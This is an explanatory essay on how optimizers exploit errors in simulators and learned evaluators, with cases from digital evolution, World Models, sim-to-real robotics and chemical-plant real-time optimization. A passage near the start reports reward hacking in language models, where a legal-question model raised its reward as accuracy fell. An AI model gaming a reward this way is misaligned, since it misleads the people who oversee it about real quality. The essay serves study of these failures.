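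Developers can search against a gate in the same way over several months by revising a rejected controller until it passes. Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it outscored the current version on a fixed set of test questions. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 separate questions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

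The overrated instructions may also have blocked later improvements, because each new version had to beat an inflated score. Stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final results than keeping the top scorer. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that were never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

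A plant's owner could likewise hold back one test until the developers have finished. If the controller fails and the developers revise it and run the same test again, that test becomes part of the search too. A larger test helps less with a twin than it did for Hu and Tang, whose errors came from using a small sample of questions. Running a twin through more scenarios does not correct errors in its physics.

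### More capable controllers and better simulators

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable. The survey covers *learned evaluators*, models trained to score the output of other models. It cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that the gap between an evaluator's score and real quality grows predictably as optimization gets stronger.

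*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a recent example. Researchers trained a language model on legal questions using an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. Over the whole of training, accuracy on a pool of 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points, and the answers became longer and included more citations.

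Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often try to limit such damage with a penalty on how far the trained model moves from its starting point. But in the legal example, accuracy had already fallen by step 45, when the measured distance was still very small.

More search does not always end in lower quality, though Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline a structural guarantee. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of an error that is the same for every candidate, which leaves their ranking unchanged. It also cites research by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

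The optimizer's curse suggests one way an optimizer's capability matters. A weak optimizer tries controllers more or less at random, while a strong one uses each result to decide what to change next. Suppose a controller has 100 settings, each either high or low, and none has any real effect. For each setting, the twin wrongly adds a random amount to the score for one value and subtracts the same amount for the other. If these amounts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a controller's total error has a standard deviation of √100 = 10.

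An optimizer that tests the settings one at a time can pick whichever value the twin overrates for each. This adds 0.8 points per setting on average, so the final controller scores 80 points too high, or 8σ. Random search would need roughly a million billion controllers to find an error that large, but this optimizer needs only about 100 runs of the twin. Real errors are rarely this independent, and physical limits restrict what a controller can do, but the example shows why counting runs can badly understate the amount of search.

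The best counterargument is that simulators improve too. If a company compares randomly chosen controllers and the errors are normally distributed, halving σ offsets an increase from about 12 candidates to 1,000. With the optimizer that adjusts each setting, halving the errors offsets only a doubling of the number of settings. A more capable controller may also need fewer retries. If half its proposals were safe instead of 1 in 20, then with unlimited attempts the gate described above would let an unsafe action through in 5 percent of cycles instead of 50 percent.

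A simulator that does better in validation may not remain more reliable when a controller is optimized against it. Wang and colleagues report that evaluators that reasoned before giving a score did better on validation tests than those that answered directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained other models against them. This evidence comes from text, where evaluators have no equivalent of the mass and energy balances that constrain a good plant model, so the effect may be weaker for digital twins.

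A second simulator that is held out of the search can also help. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the winner's score in it is right on average. In the earlier example, the best of 100 controllers would lead by 5.6 points in the first simulator and by an average of 1.1 in the second, which matches its expected lead on the plant.

Independent errors are hard to get when both simulators are built from the same records. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the common practice of fitting a model to past decisions and using it to estimate the benefit of a new policy. Some researchers split the records in half, choose the policy with a model fitted to one half and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other. This removes the shared random noise, but both models can still leave out the same effect or make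 the same kind of mistake where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues constructed examples in which the overestimate could be arbitrarily large despite the split.

They also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, in a setting where no policy could do better than random assignment. Standard model-based evaluation still produced estimated employment gains of about 60 percent. This doesn't show that real placement policies are useless, and the researchers behind one of them have since estimated its benefit without relying on such a model.

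The reactor's owner would have the same difficulty after fitting one twin to records from odd-numbered days and another to records from even-numbered days. The tank never ran above 355 K, so both twins would miss the side reaction. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which AI agents find shortcuts in a dataset that also work on the part held back for testing. The second simulator could expose the reactor's error only if it had information the first lacked, such as laboratory measurements of the reaction at higher temperatures.

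## Experiments with robots and learned world models

Optimizers have exploited several kinds of simulator error across many experiments. Some simulators calculate motion inaccurately, some leave out a physical effect such as friction, and some learned from data that don't cover what the controller later does. An error can be of more than one kind, as when the reactor's twin left out a side reaction because its builders had no data from above 355 K.

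### Errors in the calculation

Many early cases come from digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 that researchers had submitted. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, and some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

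Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. The error this causes is easiest to see for a weight on a frictionless spring. Its real energy never changes, but Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\omega$ is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second. A weight that swings ten times a second has about 51 times its original energy after one second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they benefited in the same way, because the error was small for slow movements and large for fast ones.

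In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes on a cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. A good score required low forces on the aircraft and its pilot. Some of the programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfect landing. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once for a problem he had expected to be hard.

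In another case, a simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells, which made their tests less accurate. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Between one long step and the next, their lowest cells sank into the ground, the simulator pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

These stories are a selection of the most surprising cases, so they don't indicate how often exploitation happens. They also show that repairs can work. After Sims fixed the faults, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

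Errors of this kind persist in current robot benchmarks, where they can also penalize a good controller. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports tests of more than ten robot-control models, in which the simulator often threw an object away after the policy had placed it correctly. In one episode, a can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step of the physics calculation, with no part of the robot touching it. The benchmark counted this as a failure by the policy. A video doesn't show the cause, because the jump happens between two frames. The researchers therefore built a tool that records every physics step and can replay the episode with one simulation setting changed.

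### Contact, friction and delay

A simulator can also give wrong results when it solves its equations correctly, if the equations are incomplete. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not forbid. The physicists added a rule against this, and the program then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

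In robotics, the physics that simulators leave out often concerns touch. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on controlling a robot hand, explains that most simulators treat objects as rigid and simplify their shapes to keep the computation manageable. They also simplify the motors, so the same command can produce a different force on the real hand. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lists other sources of mismatch, including worn parts and batteries whose voltage drops with load and age.

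*PGDG* (2026) tested a two-armed robot 40 times on each of four tasks. The most common cause of failure was an object slipping unexpectedly. The simulator treated the cardboard box as rigid, but real cardboard compresses where the robot grips it, and its edges become rounded. *Learning Pivoting Manipulation with Force and Vision Feedback Using Optimization-based Demonstrations* (2025) compared two ways of tilting an object. The robot's real movements differed more from the simulated ones when the object slid along a wall and a table than when it did not slide.

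In these two studies, the controller may have met conditions that its training had not prepared it for. But optimization can also make a controller depend on an effect being absent from the simulator. Suppose a robot's joint is 1 degree away from its target, and the controller measures the error at each step and corrects a share of it. In a simulator without delay, correcting the whole error removes it in one step, while correcting half leaves 0.5 degrees, then 0.25, and so on. An optimizer would therefore select the controller that corrects the whole error.

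Now suppose the real sensor's readings arrive one step late. The first correction brings the joint to its target, but the controller then receives the old reading of 1 degree and pushes the joint to −1. After that, the joint swings back and forth forever. Correcting half of each late reading makes the swings die out. The table shows the sum of the squared errors over the next 12 steps.

| Share of the error corrected | Simulator without delay | Robot with one step of delay |
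|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 8 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The two settings form an inversion, since the controller that scores higher in the simulator does far worse on the robot. *ConCent* (2026) describes a precaution against similar problems with touch. The method extracts the sequence of contacts from a real demonstration and trains the policy to reproduce it, which keeps the policy from exploiting contacts that never occur in reality.

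### The World Models experiment

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. The game is a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

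For "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 rounds of a Doom-based game in which the player moved at random. They trained one neural network to compress each screen image into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive for as long as possible, using the second network's predictions in place of the game. Finally, they ran the controller in the real game.

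In early attempts, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some of the learned games. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move so that it vanished. Neither trick worked in the real game. The controller could also read the internal memory of the network that generated the game, which made such tricks easier to find.

The network did not predict a single next screen. It gave probabilities for several possibilities, and the program drew one at random. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controlled how random the draw was. At $\tau=1$, the program uses the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest outcome, and higher ones give unlikely outcomes more of a chance. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures:

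| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210 on average. Across the five rows, the correlation between simulated and real scores is −0.91, although each controller got its simulated score in a different version of the learned game.

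One reason randomness helped is that monsters in the learned game didn't shoot at low temperatures. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10 percent chance of shooting and a 90 percent chance of waiting. The usual way to apply a temperature is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale them to add up to 1. At $\tau=0.1$, the chance of a shot falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. Ha and Schmidhuber saw no fireballs at that temperature whatever the controller did, so training didn't reward dodging.

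At higher temperatures, randomness also made the tricks unreliable. To extinguish a fireball, the controller needs a particular movement to produce a particular response from the network. Random draws often disrupt that response, but dodging still works. Too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the controller struggled to learn anything, and the real score fell again at a temperature of 1.30. Scores varied much less between games at that temperature, with a standard deviation of 139 compared with 556 at 1.15.

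Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best temperature only because they could test in the real game. Anyone choosing by scores in the learned game would have picked 0.10.

### Controllers that leave the data behind

Random play gave Ha and Schmidhuber's network a fairly broad sample of a simple game, but records of a machine working well can be much narrower. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, rebuilt from 10,000 rows of recorded data. The simulators accurately predicted recordings held back from training, but none of the 10,000 rows contained a fall. When the researchers trained walking policies in simulators that used a single network, at most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. Outside the learned simulators, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes.

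The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training records as those of a policy from the original developers.

*Deep SPI* (2025) explains that a low average error can hide this problem, because situations that are rare in the records barely affect the average. If a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 records, getting it wrong every time adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, but a new controller may spend most of its time in that situation. According to *Rollback* (2026), a controller that keeps improving generally drifts towards the states that the simulator's data cover least.

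To see exploitation develop, researchers have to compare simulated and real results repeatedly during optimization. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) did this with a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only in a learned copy of the game, in episodes of 1,400 steps. After every update, it played 60 real games on each side against a fixed opponent.

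On the side where it could win, the policy's wins in the real game rose to about 30 out of 60, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. This collapse happened repeatedly in two training runs. Reward in the learned game correlated with real wins at only 0.23, too weakly to give useful warning. Four other measurements from training, including deaths and towers destroyed in the learned game, did little better. In the real games, kills and deaths both fell as wins fell, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Avoiding fights scored well in the learned game, which penalized deaths and gave too much reward for safe activities.

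Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for deaths and adding one for moving too far from the policy with the best real results so far. Kieto also retrained the learned game on the policy's latest real games throughout, but that alone had not prevented the collapses. The final policy won 70.2 percent of 600 real games on one side. It won none on the other side, but the fixed opponent also won none from that side when it played itself. This is one author's study of one game. It used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, which is far more trials than a plant's owner could run.

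### Domain randomization

Raising the temperature made Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game more varied. Domain randomization, the method Muratore and colleagues used, similarly varies physics-based simulators. Engineers choose a plausible range for each quantity they don't know exactly. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a value from every range, and the policy runs in that version of the simulator, usually without receiving the values. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average score over many episodes.

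A trick that works in only one version of the simulator adds little to this average. In the joint example, suppose half the training episodes have no delay and half have a delay of one step. Correcting the whole error gives an average total of (0 + 8)/2 = 4, and correcting half gives about 0.37. The optimizer now chooses the setting that works on the robot, although the engineers never found out the real delay.

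The ranges must be wide enough to include the real robot, or at least something close to it. If the joint's real delay were three steps, even correcting half the error would produce growing swings. Randomization also reduces performance somewhat, because correcting half the error is needlessly slow on a robot with no delay. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) notes that most methods for moving policies from simulation to reality aim for robustness and do not optimize real performance directly. The policy can still overfit the particular simulated versions it trained on, as in Muratore and colleagues' work on simulation optimization bias.

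*AffordSim* (2026) tested how much varying the object's position in simulated training data helps a robot arm put a banana on a plate. Each setting was tested in ten real trials. The best policy, based on the Pi 0.5 model, succeeded once when the position had been fixed in training and three times when it had varied within 10 cm, the same range as in the real trials. It succeeded five times with a 20 cm range and four times with 30 cm. The wider ranges also came with more demonstrations, up to 2,700 compared with 300, so the range alone may not explain the improvement.

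### Policies that worked on real robots

Results on hardware do not support the conclusion, which some people have drawn from simulator exploits, that this whole approach is hopeless. For example, someone with experience of walking robots predicted that reinforcement learning would never control real ones, in a comment published with Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay prompted by a simulated cheetah that solved its task in an unintended way.

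*Zero-HLM* (2026) reports on a humanoid robot that has to walk to an object and handle it. The researchers trained the same general-purpose robot model on either simulated or real demonstrations and tested it on three real tasks. With 100 demonstrations per task, the average success rate was 43.3 percent for simulated data and 46.7 percent for real data. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the average rose to 66.7 percent. In 100 trials where the researchers changed the robot's starting position, the table's location, or the objects and goals, a model trained on more varied simulated data succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the model trained on real data.

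There was more simulated data than real data, but that is a fair advantage if demonstrations are much easier to produce in simulation. The results under changed conditions are more impressive because they show that simulation can cover situations missing from a small set of real records. In *PGDG*, too, whichever of the two simulated training sets gave better results in simulation also gave better results on the real robot in all four tasks, even though objects kept slipping.

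However, the policies in *Zero-HLM*, *PGDG* and *AffordSim* learned by copying demonstrations. These results therefore show that a simulator can be realistic enough to train a robot, but they don't show that it can reliably judge an optimizer.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning face a harder test, but some have worked on real devices. In the pivoting study, such a policy successfully tilted real objects, even though the gap between simulation and reality was larger when the objects slid. Most of Muratore and colleagues' randomized policies also worked on real devices, as did Silwal and colleagues' best navigation policy.

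*ReDex* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train policies for robot hands. It randomizes object properties, joint controller settings, and the noise in measurements and actions. Even so, it adds a stage that corrects individual fingers on the real hand, because friction, mass distribution and wear still differ from the simulation.

### Short plans and frequent measurements

Another defence is to give errors less time to accumulate. In *model predictive control*, the controller uses its model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again. Every plan therefore starts from the real state, even if the previous prediction was wrong.

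Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, checked a controller of this kind for model exploitation on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a single motor has to swing up a two-part pendulum. At several points in training, they compared the return the learned model predicted with the return the controller achieved, using three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The differences stayed small, which suggests that the controller may not have exploited the model, probably because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

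This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The pendulum was itself simulated, and the model kept learning from data that the controller collected. The planner also searched very little. For each decision, it made five candidate 15-step plans and improved each once, which took 75 evaluations of the model. Two older planners in the same comparison used 120,000. In separate tests of another version of the controller on three tasks, including Acrobot Swingup, performance sometimes got worse when the controller planned further ahead or improved its plans more times.

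A planner that makes short plans still relies on long-range prediction, because it adds an estimate of all the reward that will follow the last planned step. That estimate can be wrong. When Spieler and Behnke trained a related system to make a simulated dog run, its estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shortened the simulated episodes instead. Their video model sometimes showed a robot arm grasping an object successfully when the same actions failed in reality. These errors built up over longer episodes, so the team started many episodes close to a critical moment, especially one where the current policy had been failing. They also updated the video model once with data from the improved policy.

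On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that stood in for the real world in this test, average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. An earlier method without these precautions reached 50.9 percent. On the longest tasks, the earlier method did not improve on the original 13.8 percent, while the new one reached 35.8 percent. Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model, so the shorter episodes don't explain the whole improvement.

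Replanning does little to help when a model's error stays the same. Suppose a controller raised the second reactor's temperature by one kelvin at a time and measured the yield after each change. Unless someone used those measurements to correct the twin, it would keep predicting a gain from the next kelvin, and the controller would still end up at 375 K.

### Obvious exploits and small ones

Overall accuracy does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The ANYmal simulators predicted held-back recordings well, but robots running policies trained in those simulators fell over. Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game did not track the number of monsters correctly, yet a controller trained in it solved the real game. Short episodes are not essential to success either, since Kieto's policy trained in long ones.

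Keeping the controller in conditions where the simulator's errors gave it no advantage during training mattered more. Copying demonstrations, staying close to a policy with good real results, and varying the simulator all helped. The failures came from strong optimization against a simulator whose errors or gaps favoured the wrong behaviour. In the learned games, researchers also needed real results to choose a temperature or a version of the policy, because the simulated scores were misleading. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether a learned simulator ranks policies correctly and leads to real improvement, as well as whether its videos look right.

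Dramatic exploits are fairly easy to catch. Anyone watching Sims's creatures could see that something was wrong. If a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time in simulation, three failures in a row on the robot would also suggest a problem, because the chance of that is less than 1 percent if the simulated success rate is accurate. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the policy's real success rate is 75 percent, engineers would need about 530 trials on the robot for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

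A controller can also combine small exploits with real skill. In Kieto's learned game, heroes died less than half as often as they should have. The final policy played recklessly in the real game, losing 3.3 heroes for every one it killed, but it still won most of its games on one side. Kieto suspects that the learned game encouraged this recklessness, though an earlier version of the policy had already played similarly. If a reactor controller gained half a percentage point of predicted yield from an error in the twin, the exploit would be even harder to detect, because a real improvement might be just as small.

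## Evidence from chemical plants and other infrastructure

In a large chemical plant, raising yield by half a percentage point is worth a lot of money, and process engineers have pursued such gains for decades using models they know to be wrong. Their method, *real-time optimization*, calculates the most profitable temperatures and flows every few hours or days, and the plant's ordinary controllers then hold the plant at those values. Research on this method is probably the longest record of what happens when an optimizer relies on a flawed model of a plant.

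### Fit, optimize, apply, repeat

The classic version has two steps. Let $u$ be the settings, $y_p(u)$ the plant's measurements at those settings, and $y(u,\theta)$ the model's predictions, where $\theta$ stands for adjustable numbers such as the speeds of the reactions. Once the plant has settled at $u_k$, the software fits the model and then optimizes it:

$$\theta_k=\arg\min_\theta \|y_p(u_k)-y(u_k,\theta)\|^2,\qquad u_{k+1}=\arg\max_u \Phi(u,\theta_k)$$

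Here $\Phi$ is the predicted profit. The plant moves to $u_{k+1}$ and settles, and the cycle repeats until the settings stop changing.

Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin (2008) write in *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization* that one round of fitting the model and optimizing may be enough to find a plant's best settings, if only the model's parameter values are wrong and the measurements are good enough to identify the right ones. But if the equations themselves have the wrong form, they write, where the procedure ends up is "anybody's guess". Fitting makes the model's predictions match the plant at its current settings, but the model can still be wrong about how profit would change at other settings, which the optimizer depends on.

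### The Williams–Otto reactor

The standard test of this problem is a simulated plant called the Williams–Otto reactor. Two raw materials, A and B, combine into an intermediate, C. B and C then form the product P and a by-product E, and some of the product reacts with C to form a waste, G. The model leaves out C and has two reactions instead of three. In one, A and B turn directly into P and E, and in the other, A, B and P turn into G. Real process models often have this kind of gap, because engineers rarely know every intermediate.

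The optimizer chooses the feed of B and the reactor temperature. With the rate constants and prices normally used for the test, and no limits on the composition, the plant earns most at 89.7 °C. Suppose the fitting step adjusts the speeds of the model's two reactions until they match the measured P and E, but leaves fixed how those speeds vary with temperature. A calculation with the standard constants then gives the following result:

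| | Feed of B | Temperature | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's best settings | 4.79 kg/s | 89.7 °C | $191.0 per second |
| Settings at which the two-step method can stop | 4.76 kg/s | 84.7 °C | $184.2 per second |

At 84.7 °C, the fitted model exactly reproduces the plant's output of P and E, and therefore its profit. It also predicts that any small change in feed or temperature would reduce profit, so refitting and optimizing again changes nothing. But running the plant two degrees hotter would earn about $4.50 more per second. The model overestimates by roughly a sixth how much extra waste the hotter reactor would make.

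The loss is under 4 percent, far smaller than in the robotics exploits, but it would be hard to notice because an engineer comparing forecasts with measurements would see perfect agreement. If the twin also judged new controllers, it would rank the installed controller above one that ran the reactor at 86.7 °C, even though the new one earns more.

Fitting different parameters would move the stopping point, but with some model structures no choice of parameters leads to the right stopping point. Process engineers call a model *adequate* if its optimum can coincide with the plant's.

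### Modifier adaptation

Engineers can also leave the model's parameters alone and correct its predictions of profit and of the limits. Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, review this approach. If $\Phi_p$ is the plant's real profit, the corrected profit after the plant has settled at $u_k$ is

$$\Phi_m(u)=\Phi(u)+\big[\nabla\Phi_p(u_k)-\nabla\Phi(u_k)\big]^{T}(u-u_k).$$

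The bracket is the difference between the plant's slope and the model's slope at the current settings. In the Williams–Otto example, the model's slope with temperature is zero at the stopping point, while the plant's is about +2.8 dollars per second per degree. The correction adds that amount for each degree above 84.7 °C, so the optimizer now recommends a hotter reactor.

A limit gets two corrections. If $G(u)\le 0$ expresses a limit in the model and $G_p(u)$ is the same quantity on the plant, the corrected limit is

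$$G(u)+\big[G_p(u_k)-G(u_k)\big]+\big[\nabla G_p(u_k)-\nabla G(u_k)\big]^{T}(u-u_k)\le 0.$$

If the first reactor's twin forecasts a peak of 94.6 °C and the plant reaches 95.1 °C, the first bracket adds 0.5 °C to every later forecast. The optimizer then has to keep the uncorrected forecast below 94.5 °C to respect the 95 °C limit. The second bracket corrects the twin's forecast of how the peak changes with the settings.

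If the procedure settles, the final point satisfies the plant's own conditions for an optimum, even if the model leaves out a reaction. At the current settings, the corrected model has the same slopes as the plant and the same distance from each limit. The optimizer stops changing the settings only if no small permitted change would improve the profit predicted by the corrected model. Because the slopes and distances match, no such change would improve the plant's profit either, to a first approximation. Slides by Bonvin, one of the method's developers, show it reaching the plant's optimum on the Williams–Otto reactor.

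This guarantee applies only if the procedure settles, which it may not. The model's predicted profit also needs to curve downwards around the plant's best settings. The second reactor's twin lacks this curvature because it predicts a yield that rises in a straight line. At 355 K the corrected line still slopes upwards, so the optimizer jumps to the 375 K limit. The measured slope there is negative, so the optimizer jumps back to its lowest permitted temperature. Moving only part of the way each time makes the swings smaller. Marchetti and colleagues add that engineers can ensure the right curvature by replacing the model with a simpler approximation chosen for its shape.

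The method's main drawback is that somebody has to disturb the plant to measure its slopes. The simplest way is to change one setting at a time, wait for the plant to settle and record the profit. With two settings, this takes three steady states, including the starting one. With five settings, it takes six steady states, so if the plant needs six hours to reach each one, every correction takes a day and a half.

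Noise makes the slope harder to measure. If each profit reading has a random error of $1 per second, the difference between two readings has an error of about $1.40 per second. After a change of half a degree, the estimated slope would be off by about $2.80 per second per degree, as much as the slope itself at the Williams–Otto stopping point. A change of two degrees cuts that error to $0.70 but disturbs production more and may push the plant over a limit. Chachuat and colleagues cite work in which the plain two-step method did better than a method with slope corrections when the measurements were noisy.

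Chachuat and colleagues also give a reason to correct the limits first. If the model is slightly wrong about a limit that the optimum touches, the lost profit is proportional to the error. For a slightly wrong slope, the lost profit is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls faster as the error shrinks. Correcting the limits also needs only ordinary measurements of temperature or pressure, and they describe it as common industrial practice.

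A wrong model is still useful. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) learns the corrections from past measurements with a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. In its comparisons, starting from an approximate model of the process made the search much more reliable. The model helps choose which settings to try next, and measurements from the plant show whether they were good.

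### Neural models that pass validation

Neural networks can fit plant data far more closely than a two-reaction model can. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) tested whether this closer fit makes these corrections unnecessary, using a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. The optimizer controlled three feeds, the share of gas recycled and the reactor temperature. Repeated searches found only one best combination of settings for the simulated plant.

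The team recorded the plant's response to 200 random changes in the settings and held back 30 percent of the data for validation. The changes covered the same range that the optimizer would later search. The models therefore never had to predict outside the range of their data, unlike the reactor twin that failed above 355 K.

One type of model, a hybrid, kept the true mass balances and gas laws and used small neural networks only for the speeds of the two reactions. The other, a *black box*, was a network that learned the reactor's whole behaviour from data. The team trained each version 20 times from different random starting points, let an optimizer choose the settings and calculated what those settings would earn on the plant.

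| Model | Validation error, relative to mean concentrations | Worst loss of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, trained on the reaction speeds themselves | 0.7% | Negligible |
| Hybrid, trained on concentrations (three versions) | 1.5–2.2% | Just over 30% |
| Black box, trained on concentrations (two versions) | 4.8% | Over 50% |

Only the first model was reliable, but a real plant could not obtain it because sensors measure concentrations, not reaction speeds. The other models had predicted the held-out concentrations well enough that an engineer would probably have approved them. Dake and colleagues remark that with losses this large, a plant might do better without real-time optimization.

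Noise and a shortage of data do not explain the failures. Most of the hybrid models were trained on noise-free measurements. A conventional model with the right form of rate equation, fitted to about 0.25 percent of the data, lost only 1.28 percent of profit even with 1 percent measurement noise. In another version, the hybrid's training started from the successful network, which already gave the right optimum. Training on concentrations then moved the hybrid away from that optimum, and it only occasionally found settings close to the best.

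The losses are large partly because the plant's profit margin is thin. At its best settings, profit is 7.4 percent of revenue, so losing 30 percent of the profit means losing about 2 percent of revenue. The hybrid models' prediction errors are about that large. With a margin this thin, an error that would look small in a validation report can change which settings look best.

Dake and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they write that nothing an engineer could compute from the data would reveal the problem. Searches from different starting points found several false peaks in the same model, and networks with similar concentration predictions led to recommended settings with very different profits. An engineer could see both kinds of disagreement without experimenting on the plant. The disagreement wouldn't show which recommendation to trust, though, and several peaks could be real, since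 some plants have more than one.

The plant was simulated, so these percentages may not carry over to a real one. But conditions were more favorable than at most plants, since every concentration was measured and the test disturbances were much larger than operators usually allow. Dow Chemical, which would use such models rather than sell them, paid for the study and employs one of the researchers. The researchers propose that any vendor should first show that its model recovers the known optimum of a test plant like theirs.

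### A distillation column in Japan

The best-known industrial trial of reinforcement learning took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that then belonged to the Japanese company JSR. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the algorithm. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the two companies first built a model of the plant on a simulator, where the algorithm trained itself. The resulting controller then ran a distillation column at the real plant for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column separates liquids by their boiling points. Existing automatic methods could not control it, so staff had set its valves by hand (Yokogawa, 2022).

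Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI* reports that the controller went on to run the column for almost a year. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, then formally adopted the controller in 2023.

The simulator was therefore used for training here, and the decision to adopt the controller followed long runs on the real column. Yokogawa had also moved towards the real plant gradually. JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, mentions an experiment on a control training system in 2019 and another in April 2020 on a simulator that recreated an entire plant.

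Yokogawa concluded from the 35-day test that reinforcement learning can be safely applied in an actual plant. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, repeated in the trade press. Thirty-five days without an incident is weak evidence about rare accidents. A controller that caused one serious incident a year on average would have a 91 percent chance of getting through 35 days without one, and a 37 percent chance of getting through a whole year.

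The trial is evidence that a controller trained in simulation can do a job that previously needed people, but it doesn't show how well the simulator would have ranked several candidates. Yokogawa (2023) defines its product as AI that can handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent", but this definition doesn't specify the extent.

### Data centres and fusion experiments

In Google's cooling system, a learned model chooses among the possible actions, while separate safety limits, local controls and human supervisors limit the harm from a bad choice. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will save energy, the electricity meter will show the waste, and the safety limits will still protect the equipment. The 40 percent saving in cooling energy is Google's own figure, from before the system acted on its own.

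Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in simulation to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines extremely hot gas, or plasma, with magnetic fields. In the experiments, TCV's conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the network at a preset time. The network then controlled the plasma's position, shape and current without further training on the machine.

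To deal with the simulator's weaknesses, the team varied uncertain physical quantities during training. They also penalized the network or stopped simulated runs early to keep it away from conditions the simulator was known to represent badly. The penalties and early stops directly limit model exploitation, because the network no longer benefits from a high simulated score in those conditions. An engineer could do the same for the second reactor by penalizing any temperature above 355 K.

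This works only for errors that somebody suspects. The plasma physicists knew where their equations were doubtful. The reactor's owners might not know about the side reaction, but they would at least know that nobody had run the tank that hot.

### Language models checked by a twin

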